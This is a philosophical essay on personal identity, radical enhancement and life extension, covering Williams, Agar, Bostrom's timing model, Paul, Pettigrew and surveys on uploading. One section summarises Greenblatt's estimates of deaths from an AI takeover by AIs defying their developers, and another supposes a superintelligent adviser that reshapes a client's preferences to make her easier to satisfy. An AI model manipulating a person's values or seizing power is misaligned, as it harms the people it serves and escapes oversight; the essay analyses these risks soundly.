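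Most of the replies concern boredom. Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, reports Martha Nussbaum's suggestion that the fear of boredom may reflect Williams's own temperament. He also cites Richard Momeyer, who argued that the world is too large and varied for anyone to exhaust, and that repetition need not be boring, because the desires for food and sex, for example, renew themselves. These are good reasons to doubt that boredom is inevitable, although most people hope for more from an extra thousand years than a life sustained mainly by food and sex. A superintelligence might also remove someone's capacity to be bored, but for many people that would be a considerable change of character, which leads to the other half of the dilemma.

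On the continuity view, a person can change character any number of times without a problem, because the chain still holds. On the connectedness view, the loss is a matter of degree. Suppose that a woman's concern for a future year halves for every fifty years that separate her from it. An endless life would then be worth about 72 fully connected years to her today, because the later centuries would add almost nothing. That is still more than anyone of her age can now expect. She also doesn't have to turn down the later centuries, because by the time she reaches them she will be close enough to want them. Williams's dilemma gives her a reason not to sacrifice very much now for the distant future, but no reason to refuse the next dose.

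### Agar on radical enhancement

In *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles* (2014), the philosopher Nicholas Agar argues that most people would lose more than they expect if they raised their abilities far beyond the human range. He doesn't object to moderate enhancement, which stays within or close to what human beings can already do. But he thinks that many of the things people care about most depend on having human-level capacities. Readers love Jane Austen's novels for what they reveal about human beings, and spouses love each other in distinctively human ways. A person whose mind had far outgrown these things might find them trivial, and so might survive into a future that was worth much less to her.

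Agar adds an argument about memory, which John Danaher sets out in a post for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. Psychologists now think people rebuild a memory each time they recall it, using a sketch of the event and a good deal of background knowledge and interest. Ronald Reagan reportedly forgot in his last years that he had been president. Agar speculates that Reagan still had the sketches but had lost the knowledge he needed to fill them in. Radical enhancement could instead disrupt recall by changing what a person finds interesting. Danaher had cycled 120 kilometres that morning and was pleased with himself, but an enhanced Danaher would think the ride no more worth remembering than a walk in the park. In Iain M. Banks's novel *Matter*, a woman from a society with sixteenth-century technology gains great strength, new senses and control over her own pain, and then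 cares less and less about who she used to be.

The argument about memory is too weak to support Agar's conclusion. Reagan could not recall his past, whereas the enhanced being could recall hers but would choose not to. Many adults never look at their school exercise books, but their schooldays still shaped their character. Agar's first argument does not depend on memory, only on the prediction that greater capacities will make human attachments seem small. That prediction is uncertain. Great mathematicians love their husbands and wives, and an expert on the novel can enjoy Austen more than a beginner does. But these people's capacities are all within the human range, and Agar is asking about minds far outside it.

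He also doesn't claim that posthuman lives are worse than human ones. He says there is nothing objectively inferior about being a chimpanzee either, but given his own values it would be prudentially wrong for him to become one, and he thinks the same about becoming a posthuman. The comparison is useful because it separates how good a life is from how much of that good a particular person has reason to want. It also assumes that gaining abilities is comparable to losing them. A man who became a chimpanzee would lose the ability to understand what he had cared about, while a posthuman might still understand it and be able to do more, but no longer want to.

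### Whether growing up is a precedent

Danaher (2014), in *Radical Enhancement and Perpetual Childhood*, recounts a reply from Bostrom and his colleague Toby Ord. They point out that every adult has already lived through a radical change. A child who wants to climb trees and read comics becomes an adult who wants a mortgage. Leaving childhood behind is a little sad, but most adults are glad they did. If that change was good for them, people who refuse a second one may simply be biased towards the way things are now.

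Agar answers that the two changes differ in size and in kind. Children develop slowly, through practice and effort, whereas an implant that replaced the parts of the brain used for mathematics could supply the skill without practice or effort. He also defines adulthood as the stage at which a being can make final plans for its life. A child cannot yet make such plans, which is why parents should not let an eight-year-old marry or join the army. An adult who expects radical enhancement puts herself back in the child's position, since a wiser future self may overrule her choices about marriage and career. She would have no posthuman parents to guide her, and if each enhanced self wants further enhancement, she may never reach adulthood in Agar's sense.

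Danaher objects that this definition comes close to assuming the conclusion, because it makes ordinary adulthood the stage after which nobody's plans need revising. He adds that the first people to be enhanced could guide the next. Agar replies that his definition rests on rational capacities, which human adults have even when they use them badly. He also points out that most children want to grow up, and that an adult who does not want to become posthuman need not accept a posthuman's verdict on her life. This is his best answer, but it leaves a person who does want to be enhanced in much the same position as the child.

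Blackford thinks a person considering radical enhancement is in a slightly worse position than a child looking ahead to adulthood or a medical student. Children have watched adults all their lives, and medical students have met doctors, so both know roughly what they are choosing, but nobody has yet met a radically enhanced person. He therefore compares the choice to a risky adventure rather than an ordinary ambition, and recommends starting with moderate enhancements, with time to take stock between them.

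Danaher also asks why the change could not be gradual, with each stage strongly linked to the one before. Agar answers that dementia is gradual too, and people are still right to try to prevent it. He is right that slowness cannot make a bad result good. But dementia is bad because of what it destroys, so it is a poor guide to a change that keeps old abilities and adds new ones. A better test is how much of what a person now cares about would survive the change. Hawkins (2019), in *Well-Being, the Self, and Radical Change*, defines radical change as a change in several of someone's core values or in a deeper feature of her psychology. By that measure, a woman who doubled her memory and went on loving the same people would have changed less than one who joined a cult and took on its values.

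The gladness of adults is also weaker evidence than Bostrom and Ord suggest. McMahan describes a girl born with spina bifida that her mother could have prevented. Her condition affects whom she meets, what work she does, whom she marries and which children she has. As an adult, she may reasonably prefer this life to the healthier one she could have had, because nearly everyone and everything she loves belongs to it. That does not mean the condition was good for her. People tend to be attached to the lives they have, so an enhanced being's satisfaction would not show that the woman who chose enhancement had gained by it. Growing up does show that people can be right to want a future self with different tastes. A child's death is terrible partly because of the adulthood it prevents, so a theory that gives the child almost no stake in that adulthood discounts the child's future too steeply.

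### Forty years or fourteen hundred

How much risk someone should accept for a longer life depends heavily on how steeply concern fades. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) analyses this choice assuming that concern does not fade at all. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. Without superintelligence, he puts the average remaining life expectancy of people now alive at 40 years. If it goes well, he supposes that rejuvenation medicine would hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy twenty-year-old, about 0.07 per cent a year, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. If it goes badly, he supposes that everyone dies at once.

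Let x be the probability that it goes badly. Building it raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true whenever x is below about 97 per cent. The general version allows the quality of life to change as well. If m is the yearly risk of death and q is how good a year of life is, with 0 for life without superintelligence and 1 for life after it succeeds, the condition is:

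x < 1 − q₀m₁ / (q₁m₀)

The result depends heavily on how many years people would gain. If success raised life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, the limit at equal quality would fall to one third.

Bostrom then considers waiting while researchers make the technology safer. If the risk of disaster starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, his formula gives a best delay of about eight months. If it starts at 50 per cent, the best delay is a little over nine years. With a longer wait, people would lose more expected years to ordinary deaths than they would gain from the added safety. In most of his scenarios, the ideal is to reach the capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it fully. He also tries a version in which extra years matter less to someone who already has many, noting that few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining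 years and dying immediately. The best policy is then more cautious, but the general pattern holds.

Bostrom counts only the interests of people now alive, and he assumes that they are the ones who will live the extra years. This assumption is reasonably safe as far as survival goes. He relies on medicine that restores the body and deliberately leaves out uploading, so animalists and brain-based materialists can accept it. But he also counts the thousandth year as worth as much to a person today as the tenth, and McMahan rejects this way of counting years when he discusses the fetus.

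### Letting concern fade

Adding one term to Bostrom's formula shows how much this matters. The extension is only an illustration and is not in his paper. Suppose that a person's concern for her future fades at a constant yearly rate k, which may differ between the two outcomes. A future year then loses weight for her both because she may be dead by then and because she has less of a stake in it, so k simply adds to the risk of death:

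tolerable risk = 1 − q₀(m₁ + k₁) / (q₁(m₀ + k₀))

On the continuity view, k is zero and Bostrom's limit stays at 97 per cent. If concern halves every fifty years in both outcomes, k is about 0.014. The 40 years are then worth about 26 fully connected years and the 1,400 years about 69, so the limit falls to 62 per cent. The table adds two cases in which success makes people change faster.

| How fast concern halves | Worth of life without superintelligence, in fully connected years | Worth of life after success | Highest tolerable risk at equal quality | Highest tolerable risk if life becomes twice as good |
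|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never (continuity view) | 40 | 1,400 | 97% | 99% |
| Every 50 years in both outcomes | 26 | 69 | 62% | 81% |
| Every 50 years without it, every 25 after success | 26 | 35 | 27% | 63% |
| Every 50 years without it, every 10 after success | 26 | 14 | None | 10% |

In the last row, life would have to become about 1.8 times better before any risk was worth taking. If life stays equally good, no risk is worth taking when concern after success halves faster than about every eighteen years. A person can lose by accepting 1,400 years of future life if she will soon become someone whose life means little to her now.

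Mathematically, k works like the time discount that Bostrom uses elsewhere in the paper, where he tries rates of 1.5, 3 and 5 per cent a year. If concern halves every fifty years, k is close to his lowest rate, and if it halves every ten, k is above his highest. Like his discount, k favours waiting when life afterwards would be no better. With a starting risk of 20 per cent that falls by a tenth each year, concern that halves every fifty years lengthens the best delay from eight months to about twenty months. But the two have different justifications. Someone with a pure time preference cares less about a year simply because it is later, so her rate is the same whatever she chooses. Fading concern depends on how much she changes, so its rate can be higher in one outcome than in the other.

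Nobody knows the right rates, and concern may not fade at a constant rate. It might fall quickly and then level off. Suppose that concern halves every ten years after success and every fifty without it, as in the last row, but that 5 per cent of it never fades in either outcome. The tolerable risk at equal quality then rises from zero to about 68 per cent, because 5 per cent of 1,400 years is 70 years. Even a permanent 1 per cent would justify a risk of about 8 per cent. McMahan's continuity of consciousness might provide such a minimum, but he doubts that it supports much, if any, concern for distant benefits. So whether a bare continuing consciousness gives someone a small stake in her far future, or none, can matter more than how fast she changes.

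The figures also describe an average person. Someone with ten years left has less to lose, and even under the assumptions in the last row she could accept a risk of about 38 per cent. This supports Danaher's complaint that Agar compares enhancement with a flourishing adult life when, for some people, the alternative is death. Agar accepts that people may reasonably risk death to escape a greater risk of it.

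The model also leaves out the possibility that superintelligence causes prolonged suffering, for which McMahan's treatment of pain suggests a much lower rate of fading. It gives no weight to people not yet born, or to later selves who will want their years of life as much as anyone wants theirs now. Because the risk would fall on everyone, a limit that suits one person's interests does not entitle her to impose it on others.

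The model also links longer life to faster change, but people may be able to have one without the other. Agar says his argument gives no grounds for rejecting radical life extension. Someone could take the medicine that keeps her as healthy as a twenty-year-old and refuse or postpone the implants that would remake her mind. Her concern might then fade no faster than in an ordinary life, which would put her back in the second row of the table.

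## Whose values should judge a transformed life

Someone who takes the medicine and puts off the implants will have to reconsider them next year, and perhaps every year for centuries. How quickly her concern fades determines how much a later life counts for her, but not whether that life would be a good one. The people she could ask about that, including the being she would become, will disagree because they care about different things.

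### One violinist, two offers

A violinist plays in a quartet and looks after her sick brother. A superintelligence offers to rebuild her mind for a kind of mathematics that no human can do. She would work at it for six hundred years with enormous pleasure, but would lose all interest in the quartet and in her brother. The superintelligence also offers her an alternative in which she would sort gravel by colour for just as long and with just as much pleasure. Assume for now that she would survive either change.

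Both offers are bad by her present values, because she wants to play Schubert and see her brother through his illness. Letting these values decide firmly protects her against having her mind rewritten against her will, since later changes to her mind can't alter what she wanted beforehand. But people's present values may rest on poor information. The violinist may be refusing the mathematics because she imagines that six centuries of it would be like school algebra. People's answers also depend on how someone asks the question. *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (Bostrom, 2008) cites a survey in which only 27 per cent of people said they would like to live to 100 or beyond, but 64 per cent later said that reaching 100 would be worth a careful diet, regular exercise and giving up tobacco, alcohol and stress.

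Both offers are excellent by the resulting being's values. The mathematician and the gravel sorter would equally hate to go back to the violin. Someone's gladness is evidence that her life is good only if she would have felt regret had it gone badly, and an implant that installs the gladness along with the new life makes her glad either way. A hedonist, who thinks that pleasure is the only good, will answer that the sorter's delight is the good itself, not evidence of it. But she then has to call the two offers equally good, which few people will accept.

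The violinist's informed values are those she would hold after learning the facts and thinking them through. Bostrom describes a theory of this kind, on which something is valuable for a person if and only if she would value it if she were perfectly rational, perfectly informed and perfectly acquainted with it. This test probably separates the offers. A glimpse of the proofs might persuade her, and it is hard to think of a fact about gravel that would. But nobody can be perfectly acquainted with superhuman mathematics without a superhuman mind, so the ideally informed violinist would again be the resulting being. One repair is to ask what the informed version of her would want for the violinist as she is now, much as a retired climber can advise a beginner against a route she herself loved. But the informed violinist would have to set aside every taste she had gained along with the knowledge,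 and it is unclear whether she could.

Reflection may also lead a person to different conclusions depending on what she learns first. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed an AI that serves humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Under his proposal, the AI should act only where it can predict the result of that reflection and where people's wishes largely agree, and it should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Applied to one violinist, this rule would leave her alone if some routes of reflection led her to accept the transformation and others led her to refuse it.

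An independent standard ranks lives regardless of what anyone thinks of them, for example by how much knowledge, friendship and achievement they contain. The mathematics does fairly well by this standard and the gravel does badly. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024), a book about life after technology has solved every practical problem, explains why someone might want such a standard. Engineers could supply unlimited bliss and even the sense that life is full of meaning, but people might still worry that these feelings would be "objectively wrong and contemptible". Bostrom suggests that people with this worry could, among other things, spend centuries appreciating great art. If they used up the art, they could slightly change what they find interesting. But someone who does that is again adjusting her values until she approves of her life. An independent standard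 would rule this out, but people do not agree on one, and even a correct ranking of lives would not settle which of them it would be good for the violinist to enter.

### Paul's vampires

So far the violinist has known what the offers involve. The philosopher L. A. Paul's *Précis of “Transformative Experience”* (2019) begins with a choice where that is impossible. Dracula invites you to join the undead. You have toured castles in Romania and talked to his minions, who are charming and think you should of course accept. In the version in Rationally Speaking's *L.A. Paul on transformative experiences*, the change is irreversible, and everyone who has made it calls it "utterly indescribable".

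You cannot know what being a vampire is like until you are one, and becoming one will change what you care about. Paul told The Good Men Project that the standard theory of rational choice assumes people can assign a value to each outcome and then pick the option with the best expected value. Someone who has tasted chocolate and pistachio ice cream can do this because she knows which she prefers. A human has no such basis for valuing vampire life, and even if she had one, she would still have to decide whether to use her human preferences or her future ones. Paul thinks the same is true of having a first child.

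A decision theorist can reply that ignorance about value can be treated like any other ignorance. If seven in ten people similar to the violinist were glad of the change and three regretted it, she could use those proportions in her calculation. Paul answers that someone who chooses a life based on other people's statistics, rather than her own sense of what it would be like, gives up something important to making the choice her own. That seems too strict, because patients reasonably rely on statistics when they choose between treatments. The vampire case is harder because all the vampires are glad they changed, and they would probably be glad whether or not vampire life was good, so their gladness is weak evidence that it is. Advice from the first people to accept radical enhancement would be weak evidence for the same reason.

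Paul suggests choosing by whether you want to discover what the new life is like and who you would become, rather than by how much you expect to enjoy it. A couple might have a child for that reason. The violinist can decide this way only if she will be there to make the discovery. If the mathematician is somebody else, the violinist discovers nothing, and her curiosity gives her no more reason to accept than to send a stranger into that life. On Parfit's view she might have a little more reason if the mathematician kept her memories, since the mathematician would remember having wondered and would find out the answer. Without those memories, the mathematician would not know that there had been a question.

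Some transformations happen without a moment of choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* uses love as its example. Smiling at a new acquaintance, having coffee with them or going on to dinner doesn't transform anyone, but a few years of such steps can. The schoolteacher changed just as gradually over her six hundred years. She could picture each next step well enough, so Paul's argument gave her no reason to hesitate, although at seventy she could not have pictured where the steps led.

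### Giving every self a vote

In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew says he came to this question while deciding whether to adopt a child. His values at the time might favour staying childless, while the values he would have as a father might favour having adopted. He proposes that, when making such a choice, he should think of himself as a kind of corporation of his past, present and future selves rather than as one unified person. Each self has its own values, and he should choose by a weighted average of what they want.

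Some invented numbers show how this works for the violinist. Suppose her past and present selves give the musical life 80 points and the mathematical life 20. If she declines, her future selves will also give the musical life 80, so it averages 80. If she accepts, her future selves will give the mathematical life 100. When those future selves hold a share *w* of the total weight, the mathematical life averages:

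20 × (1 − w) + 100 × w

This is greater than 80 only if *w* is above 75 per cent. For the gravel, which her past and present selves rate at zero, *w* has to be above 80 per cent. The method therefore treats the two offers almost alike, and whether she should accept them depends almost entirely on the weights. If each year of life counts equally, a woman of forty with six hundred years ahead of her gives her future selves about 94 per cent of the weight, and she should accept either offer. If each future self is weighted by how psychologically connected she is to it, the distant ones count for almost nothing and she should refuse both.

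The method also needs a common scale for different selves, which a manipulator could exploit. If the treatment made the gravel sorter so keen that the scale recorded 1,000 points instead of 100, a weight of just over 8 per cent would justify the change. Pettigrew (2017), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, an early draft of his book, considers other solutions before proposing his own, including one that relies on people's values about which values to have and another that relies on a single objective scale of value. These are close to the informed values and the independent standard. If either were available, it would distinguish mathematics from gravel sorting better than an average does.

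His method does have an advantage over asking only the resulting being. A nudge is a change in how someone presents a choice, such as putting the fruit at eye level in a canteen. Under one popular test, a nudge is legitimate if people judge afterwards that it was. Pettigrew takes up an objection from Paul and Cass Sunstein that a nudge into a transformative experience can pass this test merely because it changed the person's values. His approach also gives weight to the values of her earlier selves, and changing her later values cannot remove that weight.

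If the mathematician might not be the same person as the violinist, Pettigrew's method requires a prior decision about whose values to include in the average. On the further-fact view, the values of a resulting being who is somebody else are excluded. That being's enjoyment may give the violinist a moral reason to accept, as a stranger's would, but its values don't help determine what is good for her. A reductionist can include the resulting being's values by degrees, giving them less weight as its links to her weaken. On either view, she needs to decide what matters in survival before she can calculate the average.

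### Bostrom on growing up and on Haydn

In a 2008 essay, Bostrom claims that some posthuman lives would be very good and that becoming posthuman could be very good for most people now alive. He counts anyone with a greatly extended healthy lifespan as posthuman. To support the first claim, he compares humanity to a tribe that has always lived in one narrow valley. A sage who has climbed the ridge reports lakes, forests and a sea, and it would be odd for the tribe to assume that everything valuable lies in the valley. The comparison supports exploring, though the land beyond the ridge could also contain great dangers. Vaccari (2019), in *Why Should We Become Posthuman*, objects that Bostrom's case needs a standard of value with some claim to universality, and argues that the attempt to supply one fails.

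Bostrom sees that even if a posthuman life could be better than a human one, it might not be good for a human to become posthuman. Joseph Haydn may have had a better life than an ordinary man called Joe Bloggs, even by Bloggs's own standards, but it could still be bad for Bloggs to turn into Haydn. He would lose his memories, goals and personality, and might cease to exist. Bostrom thinks a human could become posthuman without losing these things, and gives seven conditions under which the case that she remains the same person is strongest. She gains capacities without giving up old ones, and the change is gradual. She freely and competently chooses each step. She can still use her old abilities from time to time, keeps her memories and many of her basic desires, and keeps many of her relationships. The change also fits the story she tells about her life.

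The violinist's offers fail this test badly, because she would drop her brother and nearly everything she wants. The schoolteacher does well on gradual change and free choice, but by the end she has none of her memories. Bostrom does not require all seven, and says we should not hold technology to a stricter standard than emigration, a new career or a religious conversion.

The comparison with growing up, which Bostrom and Ord also use, creates a dilemma about identity. If a test of identity counts an adult as the same person as the infant she was, it should also allow a posthuman change that is no more profound. If the test is so strict that growing up fails it, then failing it is no misfortune. But Bostrom describes a posthuman who, at 170, talks with friends in a language that unenhanced people could not follow. That may be a larger change than growing up, so a test could allow one and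 rule out the other.

Walter Glannon argued that nobody should want to live for 200 years or more, because the links of memory and intention could not stretch that far. Bostrom replies that he can easily think of projects that would take him hundreds of years, and that technology could strengthen memory. He adds that a long healthy life could be desirable even if we could not remain the same person over several centuries. He reasons that it is better to survive and go on developing than to die, even if the psychological links eventually weaken, and the teacher had the same reason for wanting each next decade.

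Bostrom allows a person's present commitments to override the posthuman's verdict on the change. If Bloggs is so devoted to his wife that he would never go against her deepest wishes, and she deeply wishes him not to become posthuman, the change could be bad for him on balance, however much he gained from it. In a footnote, Bostrom extends this to a person's own firm and well-considered desire not to change.

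*Deep Utopia* contains a fable about an extreme case of this question. As Astral Codex Ten retells it, the world's richest man leaves his fortune for the benefit of his space heater. His trustees do not know how to benefit something that has no preferences, so they attach an AI to it, and the heater gradually becomes superintelligent and perhaps divine. At the end, a character asks what the trustees should have done if the heater had refused early on and asked to remain a heater. The trustees could not have consulted the heater's values at the start because it had none, and by the time it could refuse, it would have been using a mind they had supplied. The resulting god may be magnificent, but there is little sense in which the original heater has benefited.

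### Greenblatt's rule for counting the dead

People who estimate the dangers of AI have to decide which transformed people to count as dead. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published in 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt asks what would happen to people if AIs that defied their developers seized effectively all power. He guesses that about half of the people then alive would die in expectation, and puts the chance of human extinction at about 25 per cent. The two figures fit together as follows. In the 25 per cent of cases with extinction everyone dies, and in the other 75 per cent about 35 per cent of people do:

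0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

His footnotes count as death any change made without informed consent that the person would consider as bad as death, or that turns her into an extremely different person. Under this definition, an AI that rewired everyone's brain to approve of it would have killed everyone. An upload counts as a death if the person would object to it on reflection, but not if she consented or would be fine with it on reflection. He defines extinction as a takeover leading to the death, in this sense, of every human within 300 years. It does not include people knowingly choosing to turn themselves into very inhuman beings.

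The clause about rewiring affects the totals only slightly. Greenblatt expects most deaths to come from the takeover itself and from industrial expansion that destroys the conditions for human life, and these count as deaths under any theory. He thinks active motives to kill people, or to do something equivalent to them, add an 8 per cent chance of many deaths and a 4 per cent chance of extinction, and rewiring accounts for only part of that.

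The clause about uploads could matter more. Greenblatt estimates that an AI could preserve the Earth with less than a billionth of the resources it would eventually control, and could keep people alive purely as uploads with perhaps a trillionth. An AI that cared about humans very slightly might well choose uploads because they need fewer resources. He does not say how likely that is, so suppose that in a fifth of the futures without extinction, all the survivors are uploads who accept their condition on reflection. An animalist would count those futures as extinctions too, which would raise the chance of extinction from 25 to 40 per cent, and expected deaths from about 51 to 61 per cent, without any change in what the AIs did.

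The table compares the rule with two views of survival.

| What happens to the person | Greenblatt's rule | Animalism | Parfit's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate destructive upload that she accepts on reflection | Not a death | Death | Keeps most of what matters |
| The same upload, which she rejects on reflection | Death | Death | Keeps most of what matters |
| Rewiring into an extremely different person without her consent | Death | Survival | Loses most of what matters |
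| The same rewiring with her informed consent | Not a death | Survival | Loses most of what matters |

In the two right-hand columns, consent makes no difference, which seems correct for survival. If two patients undergo exactly the same scan and only one signed the consent form, it would be strange if the signature kept that patient alive. When a terminally ill patient agrees to a lethal injection, her agreement may make the doctor's act permissible, but she still dies.

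Consent can make a small difference on psychological views of survival. A woman who sets out to become a mathematician has an intention that the resulting being carries out, while a victim of rewiring has no such intention. The final item on Bostrom's list, that the change should fit a person's story about her life, adds a similar connection. But a single intention is a weak link if no other psychological connection remains, and acceptance that a person *would* have given on reflection creates no link, since she never formed the intention.

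Greenblatt's rule makes better sense as a count of serious wrongs and losses than as a theory of survival. He introduces it as a way of including outcomes that are about as bad as death, and he doubts that moderate disagreements over his figures should change what anyone does. Even on this reading, the rule depends heavily on what "informed" means. If a clinic sells a customer an upload as survival, and the upload will be somebody else, she has not given informed consent. By Paul's argument, she also cannot know beforehand what it is like to be an extremely different person. If informed consent required that knowledge, no one could give it. More plausibly, she needs to know which things she cannot know, as a volunteer for the first trial of a drug does.

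We also have to decide whose wishes count after consent is given. The same review of *Deep Utopia* discusses a hypothetical zone where climbers can face real danger because no machine will rescue them, and what should happen when a climber who has fallen into a crevasse shouts that she regrets her choice. Most of us would want to save her. The violinist's case is difficult because she may never express regret. She could arrange beforehand for the superintelligence to restore her old mind after ten years unless the resulting being objects, but the gravel sorter would certainly object. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, observes that philosophers have discussed at length how changing values affect rational choice but have hardly considered how they affect autonomy. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Transformative Experiences* (2025) leaves open whether it is wrong to cause someone else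 to have a transformative experience and whether it is wrong to try to prevent one. Someone who blocks the violinist's choice for her own good also prefers one set of values to another on her behalf.

### Asking the superintelligence

If informed consent requires knowing which changes a person would survive, an obvious step is to ask the superintelligence. Weir reports that some transhumanists expect it to answer, and cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) as an example. In the passage Weir cites, Bostrom predicts only that a superintelligence could lengthen lives, restore youth and upload minds. But elsewhere in the book he argues that its beliefs would probably be truer than ours on most topics, and that we should defer to them where we can. Those topics would seem to include personal identity.

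What the superintelligence could tell the violinist depends on which theory is true. It could tell an animalist whether her organism would live through the procedure, and a reductionist exactly which memories, desires and brain structures would last. Weir argues that on the further-fact view no amount of computation would help, and that the superintelligence would need "new data concerning the toing and froing of souls".

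Weir's objection applies only if the further-fact view is true, and a superintelligence might help us find out whether it is. It could find a flaw in the arguments for souls, or a better argument than any human has produced, and philosophers sometimes change their minds for such reasons. But its answer would be hard to check. If a medical system recommends a drug, doctors can count how many patients recover. Nobody can count the survivors of a procedure that the superintelligence declares safe for personal identity, because a replica would report survival too. The superintelligence could have an excellent record in medicine and physics without anyone learning how reliable it was about personal identity.

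The superintelligence may also change the preferences it reports. Suppose it talks to the violinist every day for five years and then tells her, truthfully, that on reflection she wants the mathematics. In that time it has chosen what she read, which enhanced people she met and which of her doubts it answered at length. If its makers trained it to leave clients satisfied, it could succeed by finding a life that suits her or by changing her so that she is easier to satisfy, which may be easier. It could change her in this way without lying to her or meaning her any harm.

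One check is to ask whether the same adviser, using only true statements, could have brought her to the opposite conclusion. If so, her informed approval reflects the adviser's choices more than her own values. She could consult systems built by different organisations, though systems trained in similar ways might push her in the same direction. Or, before the first conversation, she could write down what she cares about and give it to her brother, so that he could notice if she drifted. The record would become harder to use over time, because after fifty years she would differ from it for many innocent reasons that her brother could not easily tell from the adviser's influence.

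## What people and experts say counts as survival

When the violinist's brother compares her with the record she left him, he has to judge whether she is still herself. Psychologists and philosophers have put similar questions to several thousand people. In some studies, people judge identity, such as whether someone is the same person after a change. Others measure concern for a future being, for instance by how much people fear its death. Willingness to undergo a procedure is a third matter, and one person's answers to the three can differ. A man may refuse to be uploaded because he distrusts whoever would run the computer, even though he believes the upload would be him, while his neighbour may pay for an upload she believes would be somebody else so that it can finish her novel.

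### Philosophers on copying and uploading

In October and November 2020, Chalmers and David Bourget invited 7,685 academic philosophers, most of them in English-speaking countries, to take a long survey, and 1,785 completed it. The questions were very short, and the one on uploading, in PhilPapers' *Survey questions*, reads "Mind uploading (brain replaced by digital emulation): survival or death?" The table gives the share who accepted or leaned towards each answer.

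| Question | Survival, or yes | Death, or no | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teletransporter (new matter) | 35.2% | 40.1% | 24.8% |
| Mind uploading (brain replaced by digital emulation) | 27.5% | 54.2% | 18.4% |
| Immortality (would you choose it?) | 44.9% | 41.3% | 13.6% |

Philosophers in the PhilPapers survey chose between biological, psychological and further-fact views of personal identity. About 44 per cent favoured the psychological view, 19 per cent the biological view and 15 per cent the further-fact view, while 27 per cent gave other answers (some chose more than one). The psychological view is much more popular than the claim that people survive uploading. If the same philosophers had answered both questions, and everyone who called uploading survival held the psychological view, more than a third of that view's supporters would still not have called it survival. They could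 consistently hold both positions if they think the right psychological links need a living brain.

More philosophers regard uploading as death than regard teletransportation as death, although both destroy the original and build a copy. The obvious difference is that the teletransporter's copy has a biological body. Some respondents who answered "death" may doubt that a computer could be conscious at all, while others may think the upload would be conscious but a different person. In the same survey, 39 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that some future AI systems are conscious, and 27 per cent rejected it, so doubts about consciousness could explain much of the gap.

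The immortality question is the most directly about what people would choose, but its result is the least secure. Each philosopher had to answer 50 questions and could answer 50 more. Among those required to answer the immortality question, 37 per cent said yes and 44 per cent said no, so the lead for yes in the table came from people who volunteered for extra questions. The uploading result hardly changes when only compulsory answers are counted. The immortality question also does not specify whether the immortal person would stay healthy, have company or be able to end their life, and Williams's argument suggests that these details matter a great deal.

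### People who preserve brains

Biostasis is the preservation of people after legal death in the hope that later technology can revive them. McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025, *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*) sent a questionnaire to 46 people who work or have worked in the field, and 22 replied between April and June 2025. They asked respondents what they thought of whole brain emulation "as a revival option for yourself", supposing that engineers did it as well as possible.

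Of the 22 practitioners who answered, thirteen mostly or fully expected that emulation would be revival and allow "continuity of experience", and three more leaned that way. One was unsure, one leaned against, and four mostly or fully expected that it would not be revival. That makes 73 per cent in favour, compared with 27.5 per cent of the philosophers asked about uploading. The practitioners know far more about brains than most philosophers do, but they know how to preserve and scan tissue, and both groups' answers already assume that this works. People who think that emulation is death also have less reason to enter a field where many expect it to be the first workable method of revival, a selection effect that McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge.

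Some of the 22 answers may be guesses about other people, because respondents with no interest in biostasis for themselves could imagine how someone they knew would answer. The options also combined revival with continuity of experience, so none fitted Parfit's followers who think that the emulation would keep what matters whether or not it was the same person. Of the philosophers asked about the teletransporter, 7.5 per cent said there was no fact of the matter, an answer the practitioners could not choose. A 2023 survey of cryonicists that McKenzie and colleagues cite came closer to Parfit's question. About half of the cryonicists felt that an emulation would be them "in the ways that matter".

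Someone could confidently answer yes to the practitioners' question and still decide not to be uploaded. McKenzie and colleagues point out that someone who expects to wake up in a computer has more to fear from its owner than someone who expects a stranger to wake up there. One respondent also observed that a faithful emulation of an enthusiast would still be enthusiastic, while an emulation of a sceptic would be unhappy to learn what it was running on. In interviews, the first uploads would therefore mostly repeat what their originals believed.

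### Moral character and the direction of change

The public seems to care less about memory than many philosophical theories suggest. In *The Essential Moral Self* (2014), the psychologist Nina Strohminger and the philosopher Shaun Nichols asked people to imagine changes to a person, such as a pill that altered a single trait, and to rate how much he would still be himself. Participants judged that changes to moral traits, such as honesty or cruelty, disrupted identity more than changes to memories, tastes or perception. Strohminger and Nichols then studied 248 people whose relatives had neurodegenerative diseases. Families reported the greatest loss of identity in frontotemporal dementia, which often damages moral behaviour while sparing memory in its early stages. They reported less in Alzheimer's disease, which affects memory first.

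By this standard, a victim of imposed rewriting has changed more than an upload that has lost a few years of memories. Families also reported that their relationship with a patient had suffered more when the patient no longer seemed to them like the same person.

Whether people think someone has survived a change also depends on whether the change is for better or worse. In *Personal Identity and the Phineas Gage Effect* (2015), the philosopher Kevin Tobia gave people versions of the story of Phineas Gage, a railway foreman who survived an iron rod through the skull. In one version a kind man becomes cruel after the accident, and in another a cruel man becomes kind. The two changes are equally large, but people were more inclined to say that Gage was no longer the same man when he had become cruel. One explanation is that they think everyone's true self is good, so an improvement seems to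 reveal the real person.

Parfit's relation R doesn't allow for this asymmetry, because losing a trait weakens the connection by the same amount whether the trait was a virtue or a vice. The asymmetry also suggests that if people like each change a superintelligence offers, as the schoolteacher liked hers, and regard it as an improvement, they may judge that they are still themselves, even if equally large changes for the worse would alarm them.

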